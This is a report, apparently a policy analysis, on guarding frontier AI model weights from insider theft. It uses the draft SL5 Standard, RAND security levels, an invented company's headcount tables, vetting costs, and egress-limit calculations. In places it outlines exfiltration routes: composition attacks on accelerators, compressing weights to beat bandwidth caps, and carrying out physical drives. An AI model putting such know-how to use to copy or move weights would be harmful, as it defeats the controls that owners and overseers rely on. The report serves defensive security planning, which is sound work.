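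Even in the outer network, she cannot download datasets or software packages directly. Outside data first goes to a physically separate staging area, where automated tools check it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate AI systems. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the best available checks would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

These rules change who belongs in the high-access population. An engineer who could once log in to a machine and copy the weights now needs a signed program to do it. Anyone who can get a harmful program signed without real scrutiny is now counted instead of such engineers. The draft calls for *dual authorization*, approval by two people, for critical operations on covered models.

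The draft's rules on buildings may work against the purpose of the partition. Thiergart and colleagues place every access point to the SL5 Network in a Red Zone, a shielded enclosure modelled on the rooms in which American agencies handle intelligence secrets. Only people vetted to SenL-5, the highest of five levels, may enter one without an escort. Read literally, the rule applies even to researchers who never touch the weights, so the company would have to put many more people through its most expensive vetting or employ many escorts to take researchers to their desks. The drafters may not intend this, since they describe SenL-5 as a level for those who look after the weights.

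They also have not decided whether an enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own racks, and they give no figure for the limit on outgoing traffic.

### Confidential computing

AI chips, or *accelerators*, sit inside an ordinary computer called the host. The host's operating system normally controls the accelerator's memory, so even with signed code and locked rooms, an administrator of the host can read that memory, including the decrypted weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent the host and its administrators from doing so.

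Thiergart and colleagues describe a sequence in which the accelerator protects itself:

1. When it starts, the accelerator checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, and records what it has loaded.
2. It signs this record with a secret key built into the chip. The system that supplies the weights can check the signature before it sends anything, a step known as *attestation*.
3. The weights arrive encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory and only then decrypts them.
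4. After the calculation, it encrypts the results before it lets the host back in.

If all four steps work, the people who run the host no longer belong in the high-access population. For the invented company, this could cut the count of 60 by up to 34: the 30 engineers who can change software on the machines and the cloud provider's four administrators. Any of them who could sign code for the accelerator on their own would still count. The manufacturer's staff also become more important, because an accelerator that trusts the manufacturer's signature will accept any firmware they sign.

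RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, although the technology for AI chips was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Under RAND's conditions for using it at SL4, the protected environment must resist physical attack, and the key that decrypts the weights must never leave it. The company must audit the code that runs inside in advance. That code may output only the model's response, because otherwise an approved program could decrypt the weights and send them out.

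Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial accelerators still had three gaps as of March 2026. The first is that an accelerator may depend on another chip for its security. On Nvidia's Blackwell, a protected environment in the host's main processor helps isolate the accelerator's memory and verify its code. An attacker who defeats that processor's protection may therefore defeat the accelerator's too. The draft requires the accelerator to enforce both memory isolation and code verification itself.

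The second gap is physical attack, which manufacturers still exclude from the threats their chips are meant to resist. Weights have to be unencrypted while the chip calculates with them, so its computing cores and memory are natural targets. The draft requires both to be protected against tampering, and the links between accelerators to be encrypted.

The third gap is that authorised operations can do harm in combination. One approved operation might copy numbers from one part of memory to another, and a second might send part of the memory out as the model's answer. Both are necessary and harmless in normal use, but a hostile host could send out the weights by running them in the wrong order. Thiergart and colleagues call this a *composition attack* and report that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

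The drafters consider two remedies promising. The first is to have the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not rely on the host's processor at all. The second is to combine many small operations into a few large ones that the company has checked for leaks, which leaves the host fewer operations to rearrange. A company could do this without the manufacturer's help, but its own software would become more complicated. The drafters do not yet know whether either remedy is practical for training, fine-tuning or interpretability.

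Chips with better security features will take years, because designers have to include the features before manufacture begins. Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to require these features in purchase contracts early and to test a sample of the chips on delivery. Nevo wants American government research agencies to fund some of the development, and notes that hardware can protect a model even from insiders who are allowed in the room with the machines.

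### An invented company before and after

The following example uses invented numbers to show how a partition changes the number of people who can extract a full copy of the weights without anyone else's consent. A company with 3,000 staff runs a 2-terabyte model in its own data centre and has given no copies to customers, evaluators or cloud providers. Before the partition, 600 employees could extract a full copy this way. The company then takes the five steps at the start of this section, without going as far as SL5.

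| Role | Staff | Could reach the weights before | Can reach them after | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 800 | 330 | 0 | They fine-tune and test through vetted functions |
| Product engineers | 900 | 140 | 0 | They send queries and receive answers |
| Interpretability researchers | 40 | 40 | 8 | Most run their code where output is capped |
| On-call engineers and administrators | 50 | 50 | 12 | Routine changes need a second engineer |
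| Key holders | 10 | 10 | 4 | Most lose access to the encrypted files |
| Data-centre technicians | 30 | 30 | 6 | Most service only machines that never hold decrypted weights |
| Everyone else | 1,170 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| **Total** | **3,000** | **600** | **30** | |

The share of staff with high access falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. That leaves 30 people, which is in the "low tens" that some of RAND's experts thought essential. The company has not yet split access among them, so each can still take the whole model.

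Researchers and product engineers account for 470 of the 570 people who lose access. Their access is the easiest to remove, because most of them never needed the weights file. The researchers had access because the company kept the weights on shared research storage, and the product engineers had it because they could log in to the machines that processed customers' queries. Once the company has built the interfaces, their daily work changes relatively little.

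The total of 30 is correct only if the register is complete. If the search missed an old fine-tuning server that holds a compressed copy of the weights, and another 85 researchers can still log in to it, the true total is 115 and the company's security planning would overlook most of the people with access.

The last 30 people remain for four different reasons.

The eight interpretability researchers do not know in advance which parts of the model they will need to examine, so the security team cannot write a fixed set of functions for them. Much of their software also expects to load the full weights. The company could move the researchers to an isolated room, or ban interactive work as the draft SL5 Standard does. Either would slow their research, which the company may be especially reluctant to do if it relies on them to find dangerous behaviour in its models.

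The 12 on-call engineers and administrators have emergency powers so that, if the service fails at night, one of them can change the software without waiting for a reviewer. An insider could use the same powers to install a program that copies the weights. At SL4, RAND asks for a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that other staff have time to notice a malicious change. At SL5, it asks that security take priority even while the system is down. A company that serves customers around the clock will find both rules difficult. It could instead keep two engineers on duty at all times and require both to approve an emergency change.

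The four key holders can reach both the backup copies and the keys that decrypt them, so that the company can recover its model after a fire or a serious fault. Removing them without a replacement would mean accepting RAND's SL5 rule, under which a lost key cannot be recovered. The company could instead split each recovery key between different people, so that nobody could use it alone.

The six technicians repair the machines that run the model. Current accelerators do not reliably protect the weights from someone who can open the case. Some of the six may lack the skill to extract the weights, but the company has no dependable way of knowing which, so it counts all six as having access. Until it can buy chips that resist tampering, its main option is to make sure no technician works on those machines alone.

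## Why is a smaller high-access group cheaper and safer to guard?

The partition cut the number of people with high access at the invented company from 600 to 30. The company can now reserve its most expensive checks for those 30, and 570 fewer people could hand over the weights. The savings depend on what the checks cost per person, and the gain in safety depends partly on whether adversaries shift their attention to the remaining 30.

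### Costs per person and fixed costs

Some security costs rise with each person given high access. Investigators check the person's background, interview them and their references, and repeat this every year or two. Analysts review the person's account activity on sensitive systems, and the security team reads the reports the person files on foreign travel and contacts.

Other costs barely depend on the number of people. A company has to hire its first investigators, pay lawyers to work out what it may ask, and build secure rooms whether 30 people have access or 600. Jones's *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company* describes a similar cost at American defence contractors. A firm with classified contracts must appoint a cleared security officer and pay that officer's salary whether it has one cleared employee or a thousand.

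Suppose the checks cost $20,000 per person per year, and the fixed costs are $2 million a year:

| | 600 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Costs per person | $12 million | $0.6 million |
| Fixed costs | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Total per year** | **$14 million** | **$2.6 million** |

Guarding the smaller group costs $11.4 million a year less, so the partition saves money only if its own annual cost is below that. If the partition cost $30 million to build and lasted five years, construction would average $6 million a year, and running it would have to cost less than $5.4 million a year.

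Fixed costs don't change when the group shrinks, so the saving is the cost per person multiplied by the number of people removed. At $20,000 per person, a company that cuts the group from 60 people to 30 saves only $600,000 a year. That saving alone would not justify building a partition.

The model slightly overstates the saving from the partition because the 570 people who lose access still need some vetting. RAND's SL3 benchmark, for example, includes a background check for every employee. If lighter checks cost $2,000 each, the saving falls to about $10.3 million. On the other hand, some "fixed" costs grow with the number of people who have access. A secure room for 600 people costs more than one for 30, so narrowing access saves that money too.

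### What vetting costs in practice

American government clearances offer a public test of the $20,000 assumption. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95 per cent of federal background investigations, according to Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*. It also publishes its prices. From 1 October 2026, DCSA (2025) charges agencies outside the defence department:

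- $5,890 for a Tier 5 investigation, which a Top Secret clearance requires
- $3,230 to repeat a Tier 5 investigation
- $455 for a Tier 3 investigation, which is enough for a Secret clearance
- $83.40 a year for continuous vetting, which mostly consists of automated checks of official and financial records
- $1,139 for a separate in-depth interview with the person under investigation

If a company could buy these services and repeated the Tier 5 investigation every 13 months, the interval in the draft SL5 Standard for its most sensitive jobs, it would pay for one initial investigation and four repeats over five years. Including continuous vetting, the cost would average about $3,850 per person per year, less than a fifth of the assumed figure. Narrowing the group from 600 to 30 would save only $2.2 million a year, and many partitions would cost more than they saved.

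Those prices leave out the time employees spend waiting for clearance. *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, from the job board that published Jones's article, puts the average Top Secret investigation at 57 days in early 2026, down from 163 in the spring of 2025. If an engineer costs her employer $500,000 a year and can't do useful work for 57 days, the company loses about $78,000. Spread over five years, that loss adds about $15,600 a year, bringing the annual total to about $19,500.

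Few engineers would be idle for the whole period, since most could do other work. But the investigation is only one stage of vetting, and the full process still took an average of 205 days for high-risk jobs in late 2025, against a target of 75.

DCSA's prices also exclude the company's own monitoring. A check of official records may reveal an arrest or a sudden debt, but the company needs its own analysts to notice when someone opens an unusual file, and they are expensive. $20,000 seems reasonable for an employee whom the company monitors closely, but far too high if the company pays only for investigations.

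### The five Sensitivity Levels

In the model so far, each person gets either full vetting or almost none. Thiergart and colleagues propose a graded system in the draft SL5 Standard. The company assigns every position a Sensitivity Level based on the position's access to covered models and critical infrastructure, and reviews these assignments every year. The levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. The draft leaves the exact boundaries of the intermediate levels to a separate framework document.

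| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Detailed personal disclosure | Periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Same | Same | Same | More often than SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Same | More intensive | Also report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | More often again |
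| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the employee and references | More intensive again | Also give notice of travel; accept dual authorization | More often again |
| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Also follow rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

The disclosure form at every level is a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire that applicants for American security clearances fill in. Employees must be screened again if they move to a more sensitive job or if monitoring raises a concern about them.

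The levels classify jobs by how much harm the holder could do, without implying that people at SenL-5 are less trustworthy than those at SenL-1. The eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* similarly sorts US national security positions into three levels by the damage they could cause.

Rescreening people every 13 months instead of every 18 means about 38 per cent more checks a year, which accounts for little of the difference in cost between the levels. Interviews and intensive monitoring probably add much more. Even the SenL-1 cycle is frequent by government standards. Walsh and colleagues explain that the government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five to ten years, before it began to replace these investigations with continuous vetting.

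### Who needs the highest level?

The March 2026 draft's rules on buildings could undo much of the saving, because they require SenL-5 clearance for unescorted entry to every Red Zone, including offices outside the Weight Enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues require even a person at SenL-4 to have a continuous escort at SenL-5, who must log everything that person does. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

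Suppose 400 of the invented company's researchers need to work on the wider network but never touch the weights. If the company vetted them all to SenL-5, the highest level, it would have 430 people at that level and pay $10.6 million a year. Narrowing access would then save $3.4 million a year instead of $11.4 million.

Escorting researchers would be no cheaper than vetting them. If one escort could watch five researchers, the company would need 80 escorts for the 400 researchers. At $100,000 in salary and $20,000 for vetting each, the escorts would cost $9.6 million a year, while vetting the researchers would cost $8 million.

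There is a case for guarding the offices strictly even though the weights are elsewhere, because Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research secrets, training data and model outputs, which might be visible on office screens. They say the choice of building rules should depend on whether the company is worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen research. A company worried only about the weights could reasonably ask for looser office rules.

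The rule on vetting may have changed since March. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* now requires people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves to be vetted in proportion to that access, and does not mention the rest of the network. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives 4 June 2026 as the date of the latest update. Both pages come from a development copy of the Task Force's website, so the official wording may differ.

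If this were the only rule, the 400 researchers could stay at a lower level. But the building rules in the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705* still use SenL-5 clearance in place of a government clearance, so the researchers may need SenL-5 too. Until the Task Force settles this, a company can't calculate its vetting costs from the standard, because either 30 or 430 people could need the highest level.

### The chance that at least one person turns

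A smaller group also has fewer people who might turn hostile or lose control of their accounts. If each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of doing either in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Nevo used the same calculation.

If each person with access independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning malicious in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 45 per cent in a group of 600 and 3 per cent in a group of 30. Over five years, those chances rise to about 95 per cent and 14 per cent.

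The 0.1 per cent is an assumption. For comparison, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* estimates how often people reveal a secret, using three real cases. In each case, it combines the number of people involved with the years before exposure:

- **The PRISM surveillance programme** of the US National Security Agency involved up to 30,000 people and stayed secret for about six years. This suggests a yearly chance of about four in a million per person.
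- **The Tuskegee syphilis experiment** involved up to 6,700 people and took 25 years to come out, which gives almost the same rate.
- **A scandal over the FBI's forensic work** involved up to 500 people and took six years to come out. The rate is much higher, at about 2.5 in 10,000.

| Yearly chance per person | At least one of 600 | At least one of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (PRISM) | 0.2% | 0.01% |
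| 0.025% (FBI forensics) | 14% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% (assumed) | 45% | 3% |
| 2% | Almost 100% | 45% |

These rates are only a rough guide to theft. They describe people who exposed a secret, often because they thought it was wrong, rather than people who sold a file to a foreign state. The headcounts are maximums and may include many people who knew very little, which would make the rates too low. The sample also consists of three secrets that came out and omits those that people have kept, which would make the rates too high.

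Still, the comparison suggests that 0.1 per cent may be pessimistic for an ordinary employee whom nobody is trying to recruit. The relative benefit of narrowing the group doesn't depend much on the exact value of *p*, because as long as it is small, cutting the group to a twentieth of its size cuts the chance of at least one hostile insider to roughly a twentieth.

### Are people's decisions independent?

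The formula assumes that knowing one person's decision would not help predict another's. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the same formula for leaks and explicitly assumes that they are independent events, no more or less likely because of what happened before.

A round of redundancies or an unpopular military contract could anger many colleagues at one company at once, so their chances of turning hostile are not independent. Suppose each person's yearly chance is 0.05 per cent in nine years out of ten and 0.55 per cent in the tenth, which still gives a long-run average of 0.1 per cent. Averaged over all years, the yearly chance of at least one hostile insider among 600 people is about 33 per cent, down from 45 per cent if they were independent, because the risk is concentrated in a few years. For 30 people it stays at about 3 per cent.

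Shared grievances therefore make the benefit of narrowing access somewhat smaller than the simple formula suggests, but still large. In a bad year, even the group of 30 has a 15 per cent chance of containing at least one hostile insider. Shared grievances also make two people more likely to turn hostile in the same year, which weakens any rule that requires two of them to agree.

The people who keep access may also differ from those who lose it. If the company keeps its most trusted staff, narrowing reduces the risk by more than the formula predicts. But it usually keeps people because of their jobs. If administrators are more likely than product engineers to attract recruiters, the 30 were riskier than average from the start, and narrowing reduces the risk by less than predicted.

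### What if an adversary targets the remaining 30?

An adversary who wants the weights can respond to the partition. Martin and Mercer stress that insider risk comes from intelligent people who adapt to a defender's actions, and they compare personnel security to an arms race. A foreign intelligence service that once spread its efforts over 600 people can now concentrate on 30, so with the same budget it can give each person 20 times as much attention.

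In the worst case, the chance that each person becomes hostile rises about twentyfold, to 2 per cent. The chance of at least one hostile insider among the 30 is then about 45 per cent, the same as for the original 600, so the company has paid for a partition without reducing this risk.

A smaller increase leaves some of the benefit. The total chance is about 14 per cent if each person's chance rises fivefold, to 0.5 per cent, and about 26 per cent if it rises tenfold, to 1 per cent.

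The twentyfold case needs three conditions, and each is doubtful.

**The adversary has to know who the 30 are.** The partition cuts the share of the company's 3,000 staff who could extract the weights from one in five to one in a hundred. Before it, a recruiter who picked names at random would soon have found someone useful. Now most such attempts would reach the wrong person, which wastes time, and that person may report the approach to the security team. But job titles, conference talks and gossip could reveal the names, so the company can't rely on keeping them secret from a capable state.

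The total risk stays at 45 per cent in the smaller group only if all of it comes from recruitment. Some insiders act on their own, out of anger or conviction, and more recruitment doesn't add to their number. If recruitment accounted for half of each person's original 0.1 per cent risk, a twentyfold increase in recruitment would raise that person's risk to 1.05 per cent. The chance of at least one malicious insider among 30 people would then be about 27 per cent, rather than 45.

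**The adversary's chance of success has to rise in proportion to his effort.** This may be wrong because some people will refuse however often a recruiter approaches them. A large group then helps the adversary because he can choose the weakest member. Suppose 1 per cent of employees have a weakness that a recruiter can exploit, such as a large secret debt, and that the adversary is good at finding it. A group of 600 almost certainly contains at least one such person, and probably about six, while a group of 30 has only a 26 per cent chance of containing any.

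This last argument applies less well to coercion. A state can create a vulnerability by threatening an employee's parents, so it doesn't have to find an employee in debt. It could also spend years training a candidate and getting him into one of the 30 jobs. Targeting is therefore most worrying with the most capable states, which can use a list of names in ways that a criminal group usually can't. Narrowing access should keep most of its benefit against other adversaries.

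### What a company can do for 30 people

A company can also respond to targeting by protecting the smaller group better. The $12 million a year it was ready to spend on checks for 600 people would provide $400,000 for each of the 30. Even at $100,000 each, five times the original figure, the whole programme would cost $5 million a year including fixed costs. That saves $9 million a year, before subtracting the cost of the partition.

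Some of the money could pay for more thorough investigations, but supporting staff may be just as valuable. The company could lend money to an employee in debt before a recruiter offers to, or help to move relatives who have received threats. It could also give staff a confidential contact for reporting a suspicious approach, and promise that an early report won't cost them their job. This contact would be particularly useful when a recruiter asks an employee for a trivial favour and then threatens to reveal it.

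Managers can also know 30 people well. According to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, on which the draft SL5 Standard builds, repeated signs of resentment or conflict with colleagues come before some insider crimes. A security team can talk to 30 managers and employees about such signs. With 600 people, it would have to rely much more on personnel records, and using these raises privacy concerns, according to the same guidance.

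Monitoring also works better with a smaller group because it produces fewer false alarms. Suppose an automated system wrongly flags 2 per cent of people each month. With 600 people, analysts get 12 false alarms a month and may start to dismiss them quickly, but with 30 people they average fewer than one a month and can investigate each properly.

These measures would have to be very effective to offset the worst case. If targeting raises each person's chance of turning to 2 per cent, the company must cut it to about 0.35 per cent to keep the total at 10 per cent, which means stopping more than four out of five people who would otherwise have turned. Nobody has shown that vetting and support can do this. Very close surveillance might even create resentment among the people whose loyalty matters most.

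Vetting also does little when an attacker steals a loyal employee's credentials. The company needs other measures for that, such as giving each person with access a separate, tightly managed computer for sensitive work. These measures also cost money for each person, so they cost less when fewer people have access.

### Can a private company vet people well enough?

Most technology companies buy commercial background checks, which typically cover criminal records and past employment. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) considers these inadequate for sensitive jobs at AI companies. A commercial check won't show that someone is in contact with a foreign intelligence service or could easily be blackmailed. Government investigators also examine finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and social media, and an applicant who lies to them may face legal penalties.

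Gekker and colleagues propose that the government could help by extending its clearance system to AI researchers in sensitive jobs. Alternatively, it could run only the most relevant checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. The more than 20 leaders they consulted from industry, government and civil society ranked adapting government checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

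A private company can't simply order a government investigation, and an AI company without classified work has no obvious way to get one. Walsh and colleagues explain that a federal agency must sponsor anyone who wants a clearance, and that the applicant must need classified information for their work. The applicant then completes a long questionnaire. The agency checks federal financial and law-enforcement databases, and an investigator verifies the answers and may interview the applicant and people who know them. A government adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance.

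Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited". In the March draft, they describe the Sensitivity Levels as the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, but say it is an open question whether such vetting is enough for SL5. They suggest that companies may have to seek classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new laws. The June version sets out a formal government partnership as an alternative to the Sensitivity Levels. The SL5 Task Force expects the partnership to give the strongest assurance, but says it needs the government to take part and may need new legal authority.

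Nevo includes personnel security in his proposal for a national effort to reach SL5. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 (NSPM-11) directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with personnel vetting.

State law is another reason to want that help. Many leading AI companies are based in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must tell the applicant what the investigation covers, get written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the subject of a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't see it.

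If the government did the assessment, it could keep the sensitive details to itself and send the company only a recommendation. Just Security also suggests that Congress could override the Californian procedure for a short list of sensitive AI jobs. Such an exception is easier to justify for 30 people than for 600, because hundreds of ordinary employees would keep their legal protection.

Government help would improve vetting but not make it reliable. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. It nonetheless accepts thorough vetting, strong deterrence and a low number of flagged employees as evidence that insiders are unlikely to act. A low number of flagged employees is weak evidence, because it could mean either that staff are loyal or that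 the company's checks miss the disloyal ones.

The disagreement is mostly about which adversary a company has in mind. Private checks may detect an applicant's false employment history or heavy debts. They are much less likely to expose someone a state has prepared for the job, because any evidence is probably in intelligence files the company can't see.

### Should nationality decide who gets access?

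Some American officials have considered a simpler rule that would bar foreign employees from the most capable models. They worry mainly that an employee may be loyal to another government or have relatives who still live under its control.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied a version of this rule to Anthropic, telling the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, but Just Security notes that it could impose the same restriction on future models from any company.

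A general ban would affect a large part of the field. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, whom a ban would not cover, but it still shows how heavily the companies rely on foreign recruits. Just Security argues that a ban would drive these researchers to foreign competitors, and that China is already recruiting them.

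*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* instead recommends written plans setting out who may see what, which chip makers and aerospace firms have used for decades to deal with American export law. That law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

Under the rules for military technology, nationality alone doesn't always rule a person out. An employer can sometimes grant access after screening the employee for signs of risk, such as regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, or business ties there.

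The proposal would divide an AI company's employees into three groups. Most would get a basic check of their immigration status and whether they appear on government watchlists. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether those models can help with weapons or hacking, would have their foreign contacts examined. The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most thorough vetting, based on the government's guidelines for security clearances.

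Assessing each person individually is a better way to guard weights than banning foreign nationals. Nationality may be a good reason to ask about relatives and contacts abroad, but the answers are better evidence about a particular person than nationality alone. A ban would also do nothing about an American citizen with debts or a grievance, or about an attacker who has taken over that citizen's account.

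Some legal limits remain however carefully a company vets its staff. Existing exceptions let companies share certain controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. A company has to apply for a separate licence for each one and keep that employee away from the controlled work while the application is pending. The policy is to refuse these licences for military technology. The draft SL5 Standard still lists as an open question how to screen people who are not American citizens to an equivalent standard. With only 30 high-access jobs, a company would rarely face these cases and could often move the person to similar work outside the enclave.

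## How much can one insider still take?

Limiting high access to 30 people makes a theft at the invented company less likely. If one of those 30 turns hostile, however, the company can still lose a complete model.

In other organisations, restricting access often reduces both how many people can steal a given item and how much each of them can take, because the material is easy to divide. A bank can let each clerk see only one branch's customers, so a dishonest clerk can take only that branch's records. A model is effectively one file, so an engineer who can read part of it can usually read all of it. Copying it also leaves the original in place, so nobody finds anything missing.

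To reduce how much one insider can take, the company has to split its assets or its authority among the 30. It can do this in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption that may be false.

### Separate compartments for each model

Suppose the company has four models and all 30 people can access all of them. One hostile person could take all four. If each model had its own compartment and its own staff, that person could take only one. A company following the draft SL5 Standard could use separate Weight Enclaves for this.

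The company has to separate its staff as well as its machines. Eight of the 30 are interpretability researchers, who might each study a single model. The other 22 are on-call engineers, administrators, key holders and technicians, whose jobs usually cover every system the company runs. If the company divides only the researchers, each of the other 22 can still take the weights of every model.

Separate crews require more people. Suppose each of the four models needs 15, for a total of 60. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning hostile in a year, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one will rises from 3 per cent to 6 per cent. But each can now take only one model instead of four, so the expected number of models stolen falls from about 0.12 a year to 0.06.

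That calculation treats the four models as equally valuable, but a thief may want only the newest. If so, the most one insider can steal is worth as much as before. Restricting access still helps, because only 15 people can reach the newest model, down from 30.

Putting versions of the same model in separate compartments achieves less. A version fine-tuned for customer service probably has most of the abilities of one fine-tuned for programming, so a thief needs only one of them.

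A company could also try to divide a single model between machines. Large models already run across many chips, and each machine may hold only a fraction of the weights. Whether this helps depends on how useful a fraction is. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a partial copy is far less valuable than a full one, but RAND warned that a quarter of some models might be enough. Planning for RAND's case is safer until someone has tested the model in question. Even if a fraction is of little use, an administrator who controls all the machines could collect all the parts.

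### Limits on outgoing data

An *egress limit* caps how fast data can leave a compartment. It slows theft over the network, which gives the security team more time to notice. A 2-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to leave at 10 gigabits a second, 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, and 231 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

Brown and colleagues use a formula to calculate the value of this time. If the company has the same chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing a *T*-day transfer undetected is (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table uses a 1 per cent daily chance of detection and includes results for a thief who can make the file 16 times smaller.

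| Limit | Time for 2 terabytes | Chance of finishing undetected | Time if 16 times smaller | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | Almost 100% | 2 minutes | Almost 100% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 79% | 1.4 days | 99% |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 10% | 14 days | 86% |
| 100 gigabytes a year | 20 years | Almost 0% | 15 months | 1% |

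The last row corresponds to RAND's example for SL4, which caps the data leaving in a year at 5 per cent of the size of the weights. The cap applies to all continuous connections together, and RAND wants hardware to enforce it, for instance through cables that can't carry more. A software limit is weaker because an administrator who can change the setting can remove it.

Capping each person's output is useful but insufficient. At SL3, RAND suggests that approved researchers could each receive 1 gigabyte of output a month from a server that holds the weights, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. One researcher would need about 42 years to remove a 500-gigabyte version of the model, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only ten months.

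An egress limit also slows a theft that the security team never notices. Thiergart and colleagues value hardware limits because they still hold when monitoring fails. If a transfer takes several years, newer models will probably have overtaken the stolen one by the end, although that does little to prevent misuse.

The experts who advised RAND argued heatedly about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and said they would severely harm legitimate use. The experts may have disagreed partly because many different kinds of systems hold weights. A research server that returns a few charts a day can work under a very low limit, but a service with millions of customers can't.

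### Why the limit may be weaker than it looks

**Compression** reduces the amount of data a thief has to move. Brown and colleagues conclude that attackers could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of ability, which could cut a theft from months to days. They measured 16-fold compression on a small open model and extrapolated the higher figures, so the amount possible for a frontier model is uncertain.

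A company should therefore base its limit on the size of the smallest useful version of the model, not the size of the original file. If a thief can shrink the file 16-fold, stealing it at a limit of 100 kilobytes a second takes 14 days instead of 231. Restoring the 231 days would require a limit of about 6 kilobytes a second. RAND advises assuming that the smallest useful version is at least ten times smaller than the original, and preferably smaller still.

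**Legitimate output** limits how low the cap can go, because the company can't set it below what its users need. If customers together receive 1 megabyte of text a second, that adds up to about 32 terabytes a year, or 16 times the size of the model. An insider who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers could send them all out without exceeding the cap.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this. Their limit assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave, and they call for other controls where it isn't. They mainly have in mind a company that uses its best models internally to automate research, which may produce less output than a public service. To reduce output further, they suggest that the enclave could discard the model's intermediate reasoning and release only the answer, or combine many results into a summary. The strongest model could also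 send out a short plan for an experiment for less capable models outside to carry out.

Compressing the legitimate output would allow a lower limit too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to compress text from language models. The work draws on language models' ability to predict the next word fairly well. A program can give short codes to words the model rates as likely and longer codes to unlikely ones, and a receiver with the same model can reverse the process. Because the receiver's copy has to sit outside the boundary, the model used for compression must be a less sensitive one.

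Ordinary compression software reduces most text to about a third of its size, and earlier methods based on language models reduce it to about a tenth. Rinberg and colleagues reduced it to about 3 per cent by first asking the model to rewrite its answer more briefly. In their mathematics and programming tests, choosing answers that compress well did not reduce their accuracy. For the company with 1 megabyte of text a second, these three methods would allow limits of roughly 330, 100 and 30 kilobytes a second. At those limits, a thief would need 70 days, 231 days and just over two years respectively to remove the full 2 terabytes.

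They also tried a much more extreme method based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model attempts a problem and asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits of answers have to cross the boundary. The small model got 23 per cent right on school mathematics problems that it had failed and the stronger model could solve. But it got 19 per cent right when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from reworking the problem, and the method can't yet replace full answers.

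**Physical media** bypass the network. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and limits on network traffic don't stop an employee from walking out with one, as Edward Snowden is thought to have done with documents from the National Security Agency. Brown and colleagues exclude this kind of insider from their analysis.

Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted media for large transfers, but these media also provide a permitted way to move a whole model. The encryption and the people who approve the transfer protect that route.

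RAND is stricter at SL5, where it allows no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network by all routes combined. Each device that carries data out can hold no more than 1% of the full weights, or 20 gigabytes for a 2-terabyte model, and several people must approve each removal. The monthly cap averages about 1.7 gigabytes a day, which might be far too little for the daily exchange of training updates that Thiergart and colleagues consider.

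Isolated networks also leak by accident. Many classified networks run automatic tests to check whether anything inside can contact the internet. One expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year. An egress limit applies only to connections the company knows about, so the company needs similar tests to find the others.

### Requiring a second person

If a company's systems enforce dual authorization for every way of copying the weights, none of the 30 can take a model alone.

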